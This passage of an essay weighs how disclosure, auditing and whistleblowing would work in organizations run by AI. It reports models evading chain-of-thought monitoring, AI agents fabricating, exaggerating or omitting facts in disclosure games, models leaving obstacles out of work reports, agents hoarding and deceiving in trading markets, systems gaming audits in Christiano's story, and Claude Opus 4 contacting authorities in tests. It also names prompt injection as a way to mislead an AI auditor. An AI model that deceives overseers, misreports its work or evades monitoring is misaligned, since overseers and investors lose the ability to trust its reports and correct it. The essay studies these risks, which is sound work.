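However, somebody has to decide what an AI-run organization logs and how long it keeps the logs. Suppose one organization in ten has a gap in its logs that could be innocent, such as files deleted to save storage. An informed firm worth up to $24 million could then pass for one of these. Managers or the AI systems might also avoid running a test, so that even a complete log would contain no result. A log of the AI systems' deliberations would at least show that they had considered the test and dropped it, whereas a conversation between two human managers usually leaves no such record.

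Such a log is useful only if it contains the real reasons. Developers monitor models partly by reading the text a model writes while working through a problem, known as its chain of thought. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. He thinks the method has lost its value where it matters most, or soon will, though he accepts that monitors who see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage. Auditors of an AI-run company would probably have a similar problem, because they would have more records to read than auditors do today but would be less sure that the records explained what happened.

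### Cheaper checks and cheaper fakes

Auditors today test a sample of transactions. An AI auditor could compare every invoice with a delivery record and a payment, and read every contract for side agreements like Chewco's. AI could also help investors who, like Grossman's house buyer, don't know what to ask. With little effort, an investor could use it to ask a company ten thousand specific questions, and could draw inferences from each refusal to answer. In this respect, AI should bring real markets closer to the theory.

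The same tools make consistent fakes easier to produce, so agreement between documents will be weaker evidence that they are accurate. The tools will probably help checkers most where the evidence comes from outside the company, such as a balance on a bank's own website or a satellite picture of a factory, and help forgers most where the company's systems are the only source, as with internal safety tests.

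A company could also deceive an AI auditor in a way that wouldn't work on a human, by hiding instructions in a document that tell the auditor to ignore a discrepancy. This is called prompt injection, and nobody knows how well future auditing systems will resist it.

### What agents leave out

Mahmud and colleagues tested how AI agents communicate when only some claims are checkable. In their game, MixTalk, a sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, a medical claim or a used car, and writes a message about them to a receiver. Up to half of the facts are checkable, but the receiver can make only a few checks before estimating them all. The sender gains if the receiver overestimates certain facts. Each claim slightly reduces the sender's payoff, and the sender is penalized if a check exposes a lie. The game excludes prompt injection.

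Five models, all since superseded, played both roles. To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues then changed the rules for one pair, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When claims were free and uncheckable, the sender fabricated and exaggerated far more. When the receiver could see the truth about anything the sender disclosed, the sender largely stopped fabricating and left out unfavorable facts instead. The receiver judged best under those rules and worst when it could check nothing.

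This is roughly what the theories of cheap talk and verifiable disclosure predict, though one pair of models is weak evidence for a general claim. The result suggests that better auditing of an AI-run company would replace some lies with omissions, and that outsiders would still be better off.

Senders also omitted a larger share of the facts when there were more of them. Weighted by importance, Grok omitted 8% of the facts when there were 12 and 50% when there were 24. Part of this increase may reflect senders limiting their costs, since each claim had a cost. Kimi K2 Thinking, which lied aggressively, did well with 12 facts but worse with 24, because receivers caught its lies more often.

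The models that were best at persuading were mostly poor at judging other senders, and vice versa. If that pattern lasts, a company and its auditor would have reason to choose different models.

The senders in MixTalk had something to gain by leaving facts out. Models may also leave facts out when they are simply reporting on their work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests the new models more often left out an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The finding doesn't show that the models meant to deceive anyone, since a model might just write the kind of summary that usually follows a finished task.

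In an AI-run organization, even innocent omissions could add up. If news of a fault passes through ten agents, each summarizing the last one's report, and each mentions the fault 95% of the time, there is a 40% chance that the fault never reaches the system that answers the auditor. That system could then truthfully say it knew of no fault, although the first agent's log would contain it.

Other evidence suggests that AI agents are bad at keeping secrets. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had models play The Chameleon, a board game in which every player except the chameleon knows a secret word. Each player says one word, and the informed players try to identify the chameleon without giving the secret away. If they succeed, the chameleon can still win by guessing the secret.

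With four players and 16 possible words, informed GPT-5 players identified a GPT-5 chameleon 64% of the time but never won, because their hints gave away the secret word. They would have won 23% of games by ignoring the word and always accusing the first player. Telling models to conceal more barely helped, but directly adjusting their internal representations did make them conceal. An organization may therefore leak more than it intends if it relies on a model as supplied, but may be able to keep its secrets if it can alter the model's internals.

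### How AI readers treat silence

Software that reads every word of an annual report isn't necessarily skeptical, because skepticism requires a reader to ask why a fact is missing.

The receivers in MixTalk treated omission as only a weak sign of bad news. When there were 12 facts, they guessed values a little below average for the ones the sender left out. When there were 24, three of the five models guessed almost exactly the average. Mahmud and colleagues' figures for the other two are less clear-cut.

 

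Some of that leniency was reasonable, because a silent sender might have been avoiding the cost of a claim, and senders did not want to inflate every fact. The experiment with one pair is harder to reconcile with the theory, because its receiver grew more pessimistic about missing facts as claims became less verifiable. Unraveling depends on readers being most suspicious when the sender could easily have supplied proof.

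Galanis's experiment tested a related skill, learning from what others do. Three AI agents traded shares that paid out if the answer to a question about a company's profits was yes. Each knew part of the answer, such as whether sales in one country would exceed a million. Together they knew enough to answer the question.

In the hardest version, there are three yes-or-no facts, each trader knows two of them, and the shares pay only if exactly two are true. All three are true, so the shares are worthless, but each trader sees two true facts and can't tell whether the third is true. The first trader therefore prices the shares at 0.5. This shows that the first trader didn't see two false facts, since the price would then have been zero. If the second trader had seen a false fact, they could then have worked out that exactly two were true and pushed the price to 1. The second trader leaves the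 price at 0.5 instead, so the third trader should conclude that all three facts are true and sell until the price is close to zero.

The third trader has to learn from something the second trader did not do, much as an investor has to learn from a statement a company did not make. In the two easier versions, the typical market gave the correct answer a probability of nearly 1. The probability fell to 0.73 in a harder version and to 0.5, no better than chance, in the hardest. Galanis compares this with human subjects, most of whom reason no more than two steps about what others know.

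He ran the first markets in January 2026 and repeated the experiment in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions but no better in the hardest, where they stayed near 0.5 instead of being confidently wrong. Stronger models have come out since, so this limit may no longer hold.

Some of the markets let agents post public comments. Honest comments would have settled every question, but allowing them did not improve accuracy. In 99% of markets, agents' public comments were on average shorter than their private notes, which Galanis calls hoarding. Length alone is weak evidence of concealment, since a short comment can be candid. Stronger evidence is that agents who had read about the results of earlier markets deceived the others more.

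### Costs and motives

Unraveling also depends on disclosure being free and on the firm wanting a high valuation now. AI should make reports much cheaper to prepare. But a rival's AI could also extract more from each published figure, so disclosure might do more harm to the firm's competitive position.

Human managers hide bad news partly to protect their stock options and careers, which an AI system doesn't have. But its owners could still reward it for a high share price or instruct it to withhold bad news. Training can also accidentally give it a similar incentive if it learns from whether people approve of its reports.

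In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines AI systems that run factories and make investments based on audits by other AI systems. Whenever people notice a failure, they retrain the systems to avoid it. This makes the systems better at producing results that look good to whoever is checking, so the remaining problems are increasingly ones that nobody can see. Christiano wrote the story to be worse than what he expected to happen. In it, every report is favorable and passes its audit, so outsiders could not protect themselves by being suspicious of silence.

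### Fewer people who could tell

Dyck and colleagues found that employees are an important source of fraud reports, but a company with few employees has few people who could make one. If 100 people know about a fraud and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody will is 87%. If only five people know, the chance falls to 10%. Real employees influence each other, though, and more than 100 at Cruise knew about the dragging without telling the regulator.

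*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that governments and companies serve human interests partly because they need people to work for them, and people can refuse to cooperate. On this view, replacing those workers with AI removes that check even if nobody intends it to, and losing potential whistleblowers would be one part of a general loss of human influence.

AI agents might report wrongdoing themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), its published account of the model's testing, described the model contacting the authorities or the press in some test scenarios involving serious misconduct. People disagree about whether developers should want this, since a model can misread what it sees and accuse innocent people. An organization could also choose a model that never reports anything. A thousand copies of one model will probably tend to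 make the same choice about whether to report, so they offer much less protection than a thousand people would.

### What AI developers publish now

AI developers are the closest thing today to organizations run by AI, because they use AI heavily in their own work and know far more about their models than outsiders do. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores these companies on how much they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added new companies, so the two averages aren't directly comparable.

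The index, like the *Chronicle*'s list of streetcar companies, shows readers which companies have stayed silent. But the streetcar companies could report for free, while AI companies risk helping rivals or inviting lawsuits if they disclose their training data, computing power or the effects of their products, the topics they were least open about.

An outside evaluator can see evidence that a company won't publish. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026. It agreed, as a best guess, that there was a low risk of the company's models causing catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who had assumed that the missing material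 was unfavorable would have been right about the monitoring.

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Helping competitors is an ordinary disclosure cost, though the company can also argue that faster rivals would endanger the public. Rapid progress may please investors but alarm regulators, so outsiders can't easily tell which kind of news a redaction hides.

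METR's published conclusions let outsiders learn something about evidence they can't see, as long as outsiders trust METR and developers keep giving evaluators access.

### State disclosure laws

Three US states have passed laws that make some of this disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

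California lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. In disclosure theory, a firm stays silent either because it lacks the information or because disclosing it would do the firm harm, and a redaction the firm has to describe rules out the first reason. The state doesn't have to publish individual incident reports, so outsiders will depend largely on its anonymized summaries, which begin in 2027.

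The law covers incidents such as a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer can report this deception only if it detects it, and the model would be deceiving the people responsible for detection.

Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. From 2028, it will also require annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state. These audits could matter more than the published frameworks, because a framework describes a company's plans and outsiders can't check whether the company follows them.

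All three laws apply to companies that develop the most advanced models, not to those that merely use them. If the heater company handed its management to AI, it would still be subject to securities and product safety law. Its finance chief would have to certify accounts that AI had prepared, and might have no way to check them without using more AI.
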